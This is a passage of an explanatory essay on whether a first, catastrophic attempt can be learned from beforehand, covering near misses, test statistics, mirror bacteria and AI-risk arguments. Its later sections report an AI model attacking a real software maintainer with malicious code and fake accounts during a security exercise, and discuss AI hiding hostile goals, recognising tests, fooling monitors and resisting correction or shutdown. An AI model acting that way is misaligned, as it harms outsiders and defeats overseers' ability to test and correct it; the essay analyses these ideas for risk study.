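Engineers and managers made this mistake with the space shuttle *Challenger*. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Once it had eroded a seal a third of the way to the point of failure, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. In January 1986 a seal failed and all seven astronauts died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, rejected the claimed safety factor. He argued that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign of a problem nobody understood.

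People commonly judge a near miss as if it were a success. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley described to participants a space mission that either succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each version. They, including NASA staff among them, rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

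### When a survivable trial informs a critical try

A survivable trial can provide good evidence about a critical try if:

1. The same mechanism operates in both.
2. The effects change gradually with scale, or people have evidence from the scales in between.
3. Symptoms appear promptly and clearly enough for people to recognise them.
4. People then have enough time, and enough power, to act.

The cases meet these conditions to different degrees:

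| Case | Same mechanism | Gradual scaling | Prompt symptoms | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Yes | Mostly | Yes, through telescopes | Usually decades |
| Early recombinant DNA research | Yes for the weakened bacteria, less so for other organisms | Uncertain | Usually | Yes, if containment holds |
| Ozone depletion | Yes, but the models left part of it out | No | No, until the ozone hole | Decades |
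| Accidental nuclear war | Only for the first steps | No | Yes, but often false | Minutes |

If a smaller failure doesn't share a mechanism with the catastrophe, the other conditions hardly matter, because people would be studying the wrong danger. Officers can learn from a false alarm how a war might start by accident, but not how leaders would behave once cities were burning. Gradual scaling matters because a mechanism that is harmless at one size may cross a threshold and become harmful at another. Even when the mechanism is the same, a small difference between the test and the real case can mislead people, as happened with the Comet's strengthened prototype.

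People can sometimes create the missing conditions by building telescopes to see the symptoms sooner, or by using containment to gain time. Even then, *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that managing a new technology requires enough knowledge to choose a response and enough legal, political and managerial capacity to carry it out.

The time available to correct a mistake also depends on how long the harm continues after people stop the activity that causes it. CFCs can remain in the atmosphere for a century. If the first visible loss of ozone had already been intolerable, even an immediate worldwide ban would have come too late.

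## Whether the argument needs an adversary

Unlike metal fatigue or an asteroid, an adversary chooses its behaviour to defeat tests, defences and corrections. Someone could accept that nobody learns from human extinction, but think this matters only when something is working against people. Whether that is right depends on which of three claims is meant: that the victims of a terminal failure learn nothing from it, that survivable trials teach too little, or that failure is likely.

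### Learning nothing from one's own extinction

The claim that the victims learn nothing does not depend on an adversary, since an asteroid could kill everyone just as a war could. Carlsmith points out that every existential risk rules out learning from failure by definition, so this feature does not distinguish the alarming risks from the rest. A risk with this feature need not worry anyone if failure is very unlikely, as in his example of a small experiment near a supervolcano.

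Terminal failures that leave survivors do not require an adversary either. A world dictatorship could stop the survivors from using what they had learned, but so could a lack of accessible coal and metal ores.

### Ten clean tests

The claim that survivable trials teach too little is harder to judge. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new system is dangerous. If it is, each safe test has a 30 percent chance of revealing the danger. They run ten tests and nothing goes wrong. A dangerous system would pass all ten only 2.8 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰), so the chance that this one is dangerous falls to:

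(10% × 2.8%) / (10% × 2.8% + 90%) ≈ 0.3%

Now suppose that a dangerous system would be under the control of an adversary who recognises every test and behaves well until it is over. Such a system would always pass, so the ten clean tests are no evidence of safety:

(10% × 100%) / (10% × 100% + 90%) = 10%

The result is also 10 percent without an adversary if the danger appears only above a size that nobody has tested. The calculation depends on how often a dangerous system would pass, not on why it passes.

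In practice engineers rarely know whether their tests could reveal the danger. The table shows what happens if they are unsure.

| Chance that a danger, if there is one, would never show in tests | Risk after ten clean tests | Lowest risk that further clean tests could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even a one in ten chance that the danger would stay hidden more than quadruples the remaining risk. Repeating the same kind of test can never bring that risk below 1.1 percent.

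Tests can miss a danger for several reasons that involve no adversary. One is that the danger may appear only above a threshold. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a commenter imagines a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful does not make the full-sized one any safer. This is true if people only check whether the air caught fire, but they can often measure how close they are to a threshold. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they counted neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and predicted from the trend which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction.

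Delay can also hide a danger. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure, so a five-year trial of asbestos would find almost no cases. Novelty can hide a danger too, because real conditions may differ from the test in some way that matters. The drug thalidomide seemed very safe in rats and mice but caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it while pregnant.

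Without such obstacles, people can learn a lot from practice. Carlsmith's example of success on the first try is the moon landing. In May 1969, two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. The next crew had to add only the final descent, the landing and the take-off. Some scientists had feared that a lander might sink into deep dust, but uncrewed probes had already landed safely.

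The claim that people learn too little from survivable trials therefore requires some specific reason why a dangerous system would pass the tests. An adversary is only one such reason, so the claim can hold without an adversary.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could be a terminal danger without any adversary. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from one form of its components and their proteins from one form of amino acids. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

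Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to create them, and most had doubted at first that the danger was serious. According to *The story of mirror life* (2025), the biologist Jack Szostak initially thought a mirror bacterium could not cause disease, because being a pathogen "is a highly evolved state". Ordinary pathogens have specialised equipment for evading the immune system and attacking tissue, and much of that equipment depends on the handedness of molecules.

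The group concluded that a mirror bacterium might not need this equipment. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and the lining of the gut, and the immune system normally kills them. It recognises them largely by the shapes of their molecules, and in experiments mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibody production. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

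People might be unable to correct a release of mirror bacteria because bacteria reproduce. When factories stop making CFCs, the amount in the air eventually falls, but a population of bacteria can keep growing after the laboratory that made it has closed. If people destroyed 99.9 percent of a population that doubles every day, it would recover in about ten days. Self-replication does not always make a danger permanent. People eradicated smallpox, but it infected only humans, and there was an effective vaccine. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria could persist in the environment and in many different hosts, evolving as they spread. They think mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and places, but that nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems.

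They call their analysis uncertain and do not predict human extinction, but they cannot rule out a scenario in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect people and many kinds of animals and plants. They think even a less invasive mirror bacterium could do irreversible harm.

Biologists who worked on recombinant DNA in the 1970s made the organisms under strict containment and relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Adamala and colleagues reject this approach for mirror bacteria. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a chemical not found in nature, but evolution might undo this. If one cell in 100 million had a mutation that let it survive without the chemical, a flask of ten billion cells would contain about 100 survivors. A second, independent safeguard of the same strength would reduce this to about one survivor in a million flasks. But even two safeguards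 would not protect against a laboratory accident involving bacteria that lacked them. And once a safe version existed, other scientists could remove its safeguards fairly easily.

They therefore recommended that:

- no one should permit or fund research that aims to create mirror bacteria, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous;
- governments and scientists should prevent the production of a complete mirror genome, or of a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell;
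- governments should consider monitoring sales of the components of mirror DNA and RNA.

They wanted no new limits on most research into individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting medicines. These molecules do not reproduce, so scientists can also use them in survivable trials, for instance to learn how the immune system responds to them.

The main scientific doubt is whether mirror bacteria could find enough food outside a laboratory. They could not easily digest many ordinary sugars and amino acids, and Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that many of the group at first expected them to starve. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* reports that researchers who modelled a small release also doubted that the organisms could sustain themselves. The group replies that some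 nutrients, such as glycerol, have no separate mirror-image form, and that common bacteria can grow on such nutrients alone. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that a lack of predators might let mirror bacteria spread even where these nutrients are scarce.

Scientists can safely test part of this disagreement by measuring how fast ordinary bacteria grow in blood or seawater when limited to those nutrients. They cannot safely observe how a mirror bacterium would compete in the wild. A release would be harmless if the sceptics are right, but the case for a ban does not require proving them wrong, because a ban would give up little of value. Adamala and colleagues argue that scientists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. Banning mirror bacteria is therefore much easier to justify than Pearce's rule against all technologies whose problems remain unsolved.

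This is also an unusually clear case of people foreseeing a danger. Chemists at Purdue University briefly warned about escaped mirror organisms in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Governments took much longer to respond. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and this includes creating mirror organisms. The policy does not ban privately funded work, and doing so would require further legislation.

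It is also unclear how close scientists should be allowed to get to making a mirror cell. Smithsonian magazine reports that the molecular biologist Ting Zhu is working to build a mirror-image ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. A mirror ribosome could make mirror molecules for medicine, but a mirror bacterium would also need one. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection would give people earlier warning of a release but no way to remove the bacteria.

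A malicious person could create mirror bacteria, and Think Global Health warns that someone sufficiently motivated would be hard to stop once the technology was feasible. But a well-meaning laboratory with a leaking filter could do as much harm as a terrorist. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* points out that creation by anyone could be catastrophic, so governments have to consider every actor, not just adversaries.

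### How an adversary changes the odds

The claim that failure is likely does not need an adversary either. The first flights of new rockets often fail without sabotage. A high estimate of the risk also does not always mean that people must do something difficult to avoid disaster. Carlsmith notes that someone who gives disaster a 10 percent chance may be unsure about a fact that skill cannot change. Even a careless release of mirror bacteria would be harmless if they starved in the wild, but if they thrived, good laboratory technique could delay a release without making it survivable.

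An adversary can make failure much more likely by looking for the weakness that testers missed. Suppose a system has one fatal flaw, which appears in only one of 1,000 possible situations. Engineers test 900 of them at random and repair the flaw if they find it, so there is a 10 percent chance that it remains. If chance then determines which situation the system meets, the risk each time is:

10% × 1/1,000 = 0.01%

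An adversary who can find the flaw and bring about the situation that triggers it succeeds whenever the flaw remains, which is 10 percent of the time. That risk is 1,000 times higher than the risk of an accident in the same system after the same tests, so a defence that is good enough against accidents may be far too weak against an adversary.

Evolution can find weaknesses in a similar way, although no agent directs it. Bacteria became resistant to penicillin because a few happened to survive it and multiplied. But in evolution each variation has to occur in the real world, while an adversary can study a defence and plan around it without giving any warning.

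An adversary can also make test results misleading. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American legal limit. Researchers helped expose this by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving.

A perfect record may even be a bad sign. Return to the system with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and suppose that a safe one sets off a false alarm in 5 percent of tests. It would get through ten tests without an alarm about 60 percent of the time. If an adversary made sure that a dangerous one never set off an alarm, ten clean tests would raise the chance of danger:

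(10% × 100%) / (10% × 100% + 90% × 60%) ≈ 16%

A danger that appears only above a size no one has tested would not have this effect, because it would not suppress the false alarms. A more careful adversary would imitate the usual rate of false alarms, which would leave the chance at 10 percent.

An adversary does not always make failure likely, because it may be weak or have only one try itself. Commenters on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* point out that both sides in a war may get only one try, and that the weaker side has a better chance in a single contest than in a series. If the stronger side wins each round 60 percent of the time, the weaker has a 40 percent chance in a single round but only 32 percent in a best-of-five match. People can also deter an adversary or bargain with it, which they cannot do with an asteroid.

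### Resisting correction

An adversary can make a survivable failure permanent by preventing people from correcting it. Voters who elect a bad government can usually remove it at the next election. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, and by July the Nazis had banned all other parties. Germans could no longer vote them out, and it took foreign armies to remove the regime in 1945. If a similar regime ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign armies to remove it.

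Another commenter describes correction as a race between how fast something goes off course and how fast people can bring it back. An adversary can affect both speeds and can also hide how far off course things are. People sometimes lose the means of correction without an adversary. In 1982, engineers lost contact with the Viking 1 lander on Mars after they accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They could have prevented this by checking one update more carefully, whereas an adversary who failed to disable the antenna one way could try another.

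Whether people can correct an ordinary failure depends on physical facts they can often study beforehand, such as how long a chemical stays in the air. When there is an adversary, it also depends on how the adversary responds to each correction, and a plan that would otherwise work may fail if the adversary has read it.

### Is an asteroid a critical try?

The same discussion contains a dispute about asteroid impacts, a danger with no adversary. A commenter asks whether any extinction risk is *not* a one-shot problem. A giant asteroid due to arrive soon seems to be a one-shot problem, but people might first practise on smaller asteroids. The commenter argues that if "one-shot" means only that extinction is irreversible, the label is redundant, because that is true of every extinction risk.

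One reply distinguishes a critical try from a time limit. On this view, a try is critical if making it is likely to prevent any further attempt. An asteroid usually sets a time limit instead, because people may still be able to launch another mission if one fails.

| Warning time | Missions, one after another | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 94% |
| 4 years | 1 | 60% |
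| 2 years | 0 | 0% |

This assumes that the chance of success stays the same each time, though people would probably learn from their failures. People with four years' warning could also launch three missions at once. They would again have a 94 percent chance of success if the missions failed independently, but a shared fault could make all three fail.

Some ways of stopping an asteroid would still involve a critical try. The reply gives the example of a shield close to the Earth, which people could not fully test until the asteroid arrived. Another commenter mentions a mission that breaks the asteroid into many pieces that nobody can deflect and that together are still deadly. If there is time for only one more mission, its failure would be terminal even though the mission did not cause the danger.

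With or without an adversary, what people should do depends on why their attempts are limited. If there is a time limit, waiting uses up attempts, so they should start early. If a new technology might kill everyone, waiting may let them learn more before they make the critical try.

### Is the argument too general without one?

The commenter's complaint about the label also suggests that the whole argument may be too general to guide action if irreversibility applies equally to asteroids, wars and bacteria. Wildavsky made a related complaint about demands to prevent every imaginable harm.

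The objection is right about irreversibility alone, which rules out only a policy of waiting for extinction and learning from it. But another reply in the discussion says that a problem is one-shot when a try is both potentially lethal to humanity and unlike all earlier tries. The second condition varies from case to case, and so does the remedy:

| Why tests may miss the danger | What can help |
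|---|---|
| Threshold | Measuring how close the system is to the threshold |
| Delay | Longer trials, with limits on use in the meantime |
| Novelty | Trials that more closely resemble real use |
| Adversary | Tests it cannot recognise, and limits on what it can do |

The argument can therefore support different policies even when there is no adversary. It favours practising on asteroids, because a small one behaves much like a large one and people can practise far from the Earth, but it favours not building mirror bacteria, because the decisive test would be to release them. In each case, the policy depends on evidence about what people can learn from safe trials and on the drawbacks of caution.

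Assuming an adversary would not make the argument more precise. Anyone can explain away a clean record by supposing that something is hiding, and no test could refute this if the imagined adversary is clever enough. The same reasoning would justify distrusting every medicine and every government. Anyone who claims that a particular danger involves an adversary needs evidence other than the clean record, such as a motive to deceive, an ability to recognise tests, or different behaviour when nobody seems to be watching.

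## Why writers on AI risk took up the argument

Many writers on AI risk fear that people will build a system that has a motive to deceive its makers and can recognise their tests, which would make it an adversary. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. "Alignment" is their word for making an AI system act as its makers intend.

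### From Bostrom's list to the "first critical try"

Bostrom's 2002 list of eleven "bangs," or sudden extinction disasters, already included a badly programmed superintelligence, which he ranked fourth. In his example, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine has a badly chosen goal and enough power to carry it out, but it doesn't deceive anyone or defeat a test.

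Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added to the argument the idea that a program might resist correction, in his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He retold a story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a program to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The program passed a test on new photographs but failed in use, because all the pictures of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky then imagined a similar mistake in the goals of a program that grows more intelligent. The programmers can change its goals while they are cleverer than it is, but after it overtakes them it may resist, and it would probably win.

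In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals hides them while it is weak and attacks only when it is strong enough to succeed. He imagined years in which cars and other machines cause fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. But a sufficiently intelligent AI with bad goals would also behave well, because good behaviour would persuade people to release it. He thought people would probably get only one chance, because a hostile superintelligence would stop them from replacing it.

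Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) popularized the phrase "first critical try". He accepted that people can gather information from weaker systems, but argued that they cannot learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error with a stronger one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, described the same difficulty as a gap between before and after, in which engineers have to do their work before an AI can kill everyone, but the results have to hold once it can.

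These writers read and cited one another. Bostrom co-edited the book containing Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which quotes Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses one of Yudkowsky's proposals at length. But this does not show that Yudkowsky got the argument from Bostrom's paragraph on trial and error. He was already writing about how to make advanced AI safe in 2001, and he could have reached the same conclusion independently from the idea that a powerful machine might resist correction.

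### Two space probes, a fortress and a billion dollars

Yudkowsky published his fullest explanation of the idea, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, on 4 May 2026. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Most of the essay is historical examples that support different parts of his case.

The engineers of the Viking 1 lander knew that nobody could go to Mars to repair it, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In 1982, an update they sent to protect the ageing battery cut off contact with the lander. Yudkowsky concludes that a clever repair mechanism reduces but does not remove the danger of being unable to reach a machine, because the mechanism can break too.

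That is a good reason to distrust any plan that relies on a single means of correction, but it is weaker evidence that first attempts fail. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, worked for years longer than the 90 days its designers had planned.

The Mars Observer's problem was novelty. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the probe prepared to use its engine. Neither probe faced an adversary, and NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth could reproduce those eleven months.

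France had only one try at stopping the German invasion in 1940. It had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would probably have stopped the armies of the First World War. French commanders expected the forests of the Ardennes to delay an attack for at least three days, long enough to bring up troops. The Germans crossed the Ardennes quickly and defeated France within weeks. French soldiers survived many individual battles, and the invasion happened one battalion at a time, but France could not rebuild its defences between battalions. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that a project can allow only one try even if many of its parts allow several. A shoe company, for example, can redesign its shoes many times but can go bankrupt only once.

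His most revealing comparison is with trusting someone with a billion dollars. Lending the person ten dollars first is a poor test, because a thief can see that it is too early to steal. If the thief thinks returning the ten dollars gives him a 1 percent chance of later controlling the billion, returning it is worth $10 million to him on average, so he returns it, just as an honest person would.

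The small loan would also fail to expose an honest person who was hopeless at managing large sums, but a lender could discover this with loans of $10,000 and then $1 million. The same loans would catch an impatient thief at a bearable loss, while a patient one would repay every loan except the last. The argument about AI therefore depends on how patient and how skilful a dangerous system would be.

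| Example | Adversary | What it illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| Viking 1 | No | An error can destroy the means of correcting errors |
| Mars Observer | No | Tests and past missions can miss a new fault |
| Maginot Line | Yes | An opponent can find the gap and win before anyone closes it |
| Billion dollars | Yes, if the person is a thief | Good behaviour at low stakes may be a strategy |

### What irreversibility explains and what it doesn't

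The claim that nobody learns from extinction depends only on irreversibility, so it applies to AI as it does to an asteroid. Unlike a release of CFCs, though, a failure of AI can normally be reversed, because people can switch off a program and write a better one. The failure is terminal only if something prevents this. The system might resist, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2008. A commenter on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* mentions another possibility, a program that copies itself onto so many computers that removing it would mean searching nearly all of them. Such a program would not need a plan to defeat its opponents. But most versions of the AI argument explain why the failure would be irreversible by assuming an agent that actively prevents correction.

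Another commenter lists several reasons, other than deception, why tests on weaker systems might teach developers too little. Developers often test improvements separately at small scale and then combine them in a much larger model. A system that ran a company's whole research programme would also encounter ideas and arguments that were absent from its tests, and these might change its goals. Both problems come from novelty, as did the one that destroyed the Mars Observer.

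The same commenter adds that an advanced system might recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is where AI would differ most from other engineering. Yudkowsky writes that safe experiments differ from the dangerous situation "not least because" they are safe. For most machines that difference is harmless, as it was for the Comet's fuselage in the water tank. But a test of a hostile AI is safe only if the AI cannot win, and an AI that waits until it can win is responding to that same condition. Engineers can try to disguise the test, but they cannot safely give a hostile superintelligence a real chance to win.

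None of this establishes that an AI system would have hostile goals. Yudkowsky gives separate reasons to expect that, including the difficulty of training a system to want what its makers want, but he mostly leaves them to his other writings. The commenter with the list offers rough odds instead. If people had to pass only one critical try, with the usual amount of overconfidence, he would give them about a two-thirds chance. Two such tries, if independent, would reduce the chance of success to:

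2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 44%

He expects more than one, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. He also thinks competition between companies and poor understanding of how AI works increase the danger, and he puts the chance of failure under the companies' present plans at 80 or 90 percent. These are one person's judgements, and the independence he assumes could be wrong in either direction. A method that worked for one generation might also work for the next, or a mistake in one generation might spread to all its successors.

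### How much people can learn beforehand

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in June 2022 with *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but complained that Yudkowsky often moved from this to a different claim, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected people to learn a lot from them. The researcher Sam Marks agreed, and suggested that AI systems might start deceiving people before they were good at it, which would give their makers a chance to catch them and improve.

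Yudkowsky answered in 2026 that what matters is whether people learn enough, not whether they learn anything, and that NASA had not learned enough when it launched the Mars Observer. He thinks today's AI differs from a superintelligence far more than a vacuum chamber differs from space, and that people understand the inside of an AI system much less well than NASA understood a spacecraft.

This removes a misunderstanding but does not settle the disagreement. Marks replied that each level of AI ability carries some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can change that chance substantially. Such work includes alignment research, better defences in the wider world and using weaker AI to help with safety research. He and another commenter objected that the essay gives no way to measure how well its lessons would transfer. They are right. A failure caused by a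 small difference shows that small differences can be fatal, but engineers overcame large differences with Viking 1 and the moon landing.

One commenter, a former aerospace engineer, reports that until about 2009, roughly half of all CubeSats, which are very small and cheap satellites, never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 percent. He attributes most of the improvement to companies launching many copies of the same satellite and to beginners buying parts that had already flown. Experience with one satellite evidently transferred well to others built from the same parts. Nobody has comparable figures for the step from AI that people can control to AI that could defeat them, because nobody has taken that step.

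Without a measurement of how well the lessons transfer, Yudkowsky's examples cannot justify near certainty of disaster. But anyone who wants to build the system has to believe that the lessons will transfer, and the lack of a measurement doesn't support that belief either.

### Learning as the systems improve

Several developers have made it their policy to learn from weaker systems. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it worried about misuse. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), the company explained that it had then expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly, and that it could practise for this only by treating weak systems with great caution. By 2025 it expected a series of steps instead, in which people make each system safe by learning from the one before. It calls the policy based on this view iterative deployment. Releasing systems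 gradually also gives the public and governments time to adapt.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, holds a similar view. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. In the same article, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further, arguing that people can fail at alignment many times and recover, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

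If Garriga-Alonso is right, each new model's failures would be survivable, and ordinary trial and error would work. But smooth progress does not guarantee this, because a system's abilities could grow by the same small amount every month until it could defeat its makers, and that month might feel like any other. Leike himself says researchers are still working on "easy mode" because their models are not yet truly superhuman. In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many current methods to stop working once AI is far more capable than people.

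The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that matters will reach that point quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that useful technologies spread slowly because organisations take years to adapt, and that people would not trust an AI system with important decisions until it had proved reliable at less important ones. They recommend resilience, the strategy that Wildavsky preferred, through measures such as better defences against computer attacks, which would help against many dangers whether or not a superintelligence ever appears. Requiring reliability in small matters would catch careless or impatient systems, but not a hostile one that behaved well until it was trusted with important decisions, a possibility they regard as too speculative to guide policy.

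### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is the most explicit defence of trial and error. It accepts that researchers probably won't have a reliable theory of alignment before they build AI that matches human experts, and argues that they should therefore expect mistakes and concentrate on catching them.

Developers following the plan would train a model and examine it repeatedly with several independent methods. They might look for signs of harmful intentions in its internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour, and read the reasoning it writes out. If they found a problem, they would look for the cause, return the model to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring it after release. The plan assumes that if an early human-level system were misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, at least one known method would reveal this in time.

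Anthropic identifies a weakness in this loop. Repeated testing can select for models that evade the tests instead of models that are safe. The size of the problem depends partly on how often training succeeds. Suppose six independent methods each miss half of all misaligned models. Together they miss about 1.6 percent. Suppose also that they never raise a false alarm, and that the odds are the same on every attempt:

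| Training attempts that produce an aligned model | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 12% |
| 1% | 39 | 61% |

A developer who needed 39 attempts should trust the result much less than one who needed two, even though both models passed the same tests. The figures would be worse if the methods shared a blind spot, or if each round of retraining taught the model to hide a fault without removing it. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent and varied methods might retrain and retest thousands of times without much damage, but those with only two or three methods might be unlucky after a handful of rounds.

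It also recommends that researchers deliberately build misaligned models and try to get them past every check. If a model gets through, the checks need improvement, but catching every model is only limited evidence of safety, because models can be misaligned in many more ways than anyone can try.

The plan's stated limit is that its assumptions begin to fail when AI becomes far better than people at reasoning, especially about AI safety, because a system might then find ways around the checks that no human would think of. Anthropic hopes that by then people will have trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability to help with the research. Bumpers could make mistakes survivable while people develop those systems. But people would then hand the harder problem to them, and a mistake in judging them trustworthy might be fatal.

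### A survivable failure in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had a chance to learn from an error. It was running a computer security exercise in which several models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had given the models access to the real internet and switched off some safeguards to see everything the models could do.

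According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. Models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The model described the maintainer as part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

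The institute then investigated the cause, much as engineers did after the Comet crashes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access. They gradually added information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Once they had added enough, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was not allowed. But when they let it continue the task instead of asking, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

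They concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. It often gave bad arguments about the maintainer, and they all supported the conclusion that would let it continue its task. This matters for bumpers that rely on reading a model's reasoning, because a monitor may accept a false excuse that the model also appears to accept.

The investigators next tested eight models in 100 new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, compared with 1 percent or less for three newer Anthropic models. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

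Some lessons from the incident do not depend on why the model acted as it did. A barrier that a model cannot get through works whether the model tries to cross it out of malice, confusion or excessive attention to its task. The institute has strengthened its containment and monitoring, and it no longer gives models open internet access by default in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar changes at the company.

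It was harder to learn whether the models themselves had become safer, even though nobody found evidence of a plan to deceive. A model can behave better when it recognises a test without being hostile, just as a driver may slow down on seeing a speed camera. Unlike the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, Mythos 5 acted openly enough for the institute to catch it, and the investigators thought it was probably trying to complete the exercise. The incident is therefore good evidence that people can learn from misbehaving AI while they can still stop it. It is also evidence that testing the next model, a standard way to check whether the lesson has made models safer, can become less reliable as models improve.

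### The appeal of the argument

The argument does not depend on a forecast of sudden progress, which is easy to dispute. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he assumed AI might make very large jumps in intelligence, partly because he thought this likely and partly because it was the cautious assumption. Since then AI has improved through many successive models, and critics such as Garriga-Alonso cite this as a reason for optimism. Yudkowsky complains in the 2026 essay that people hear "only one try" as a prediction of instant victory. The Mars Observer was lost even though it travelled to Mars at an ordinary speed. If AI systems eventually become able to defeat humanity, there will be a first time that people rely on such a system not to do so, however gradual the progress. Slow progress would still help by giving people more time to learn.

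The argument also supports acting before anyone has proved the danger. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a visible demonstration of an existential risk might itself end humanity, and MIRI (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and it supports an international agreement to prohibit doing so. Someone who thinks catastrophe much less likely could still want strict tests and a slower pace before the first critical try.

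The idea is also easy to explain without any knowledge of computers. Yudkowsky reports that congressional staff and national security professionals often understand it at once. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), a talk about superintelligence, opens with the Castle Bravo test, whose designers faced no adversary.

These advantages help explain why the argument spread, but they do not prove anyone's motives. One commenter thinks Yudkowsky stresses the single try because he spent two decades studying alignment and concluded it was extremely hard. Others suspect him of defending a modest claim, that there will be a critical try, and then relying on a much bolder one, that people will almost certainly fail it. The bolder claim also requires reasons to expect that the system would be hostile, that it would pass the tests anyway, and that nobody could stop it afterwards.
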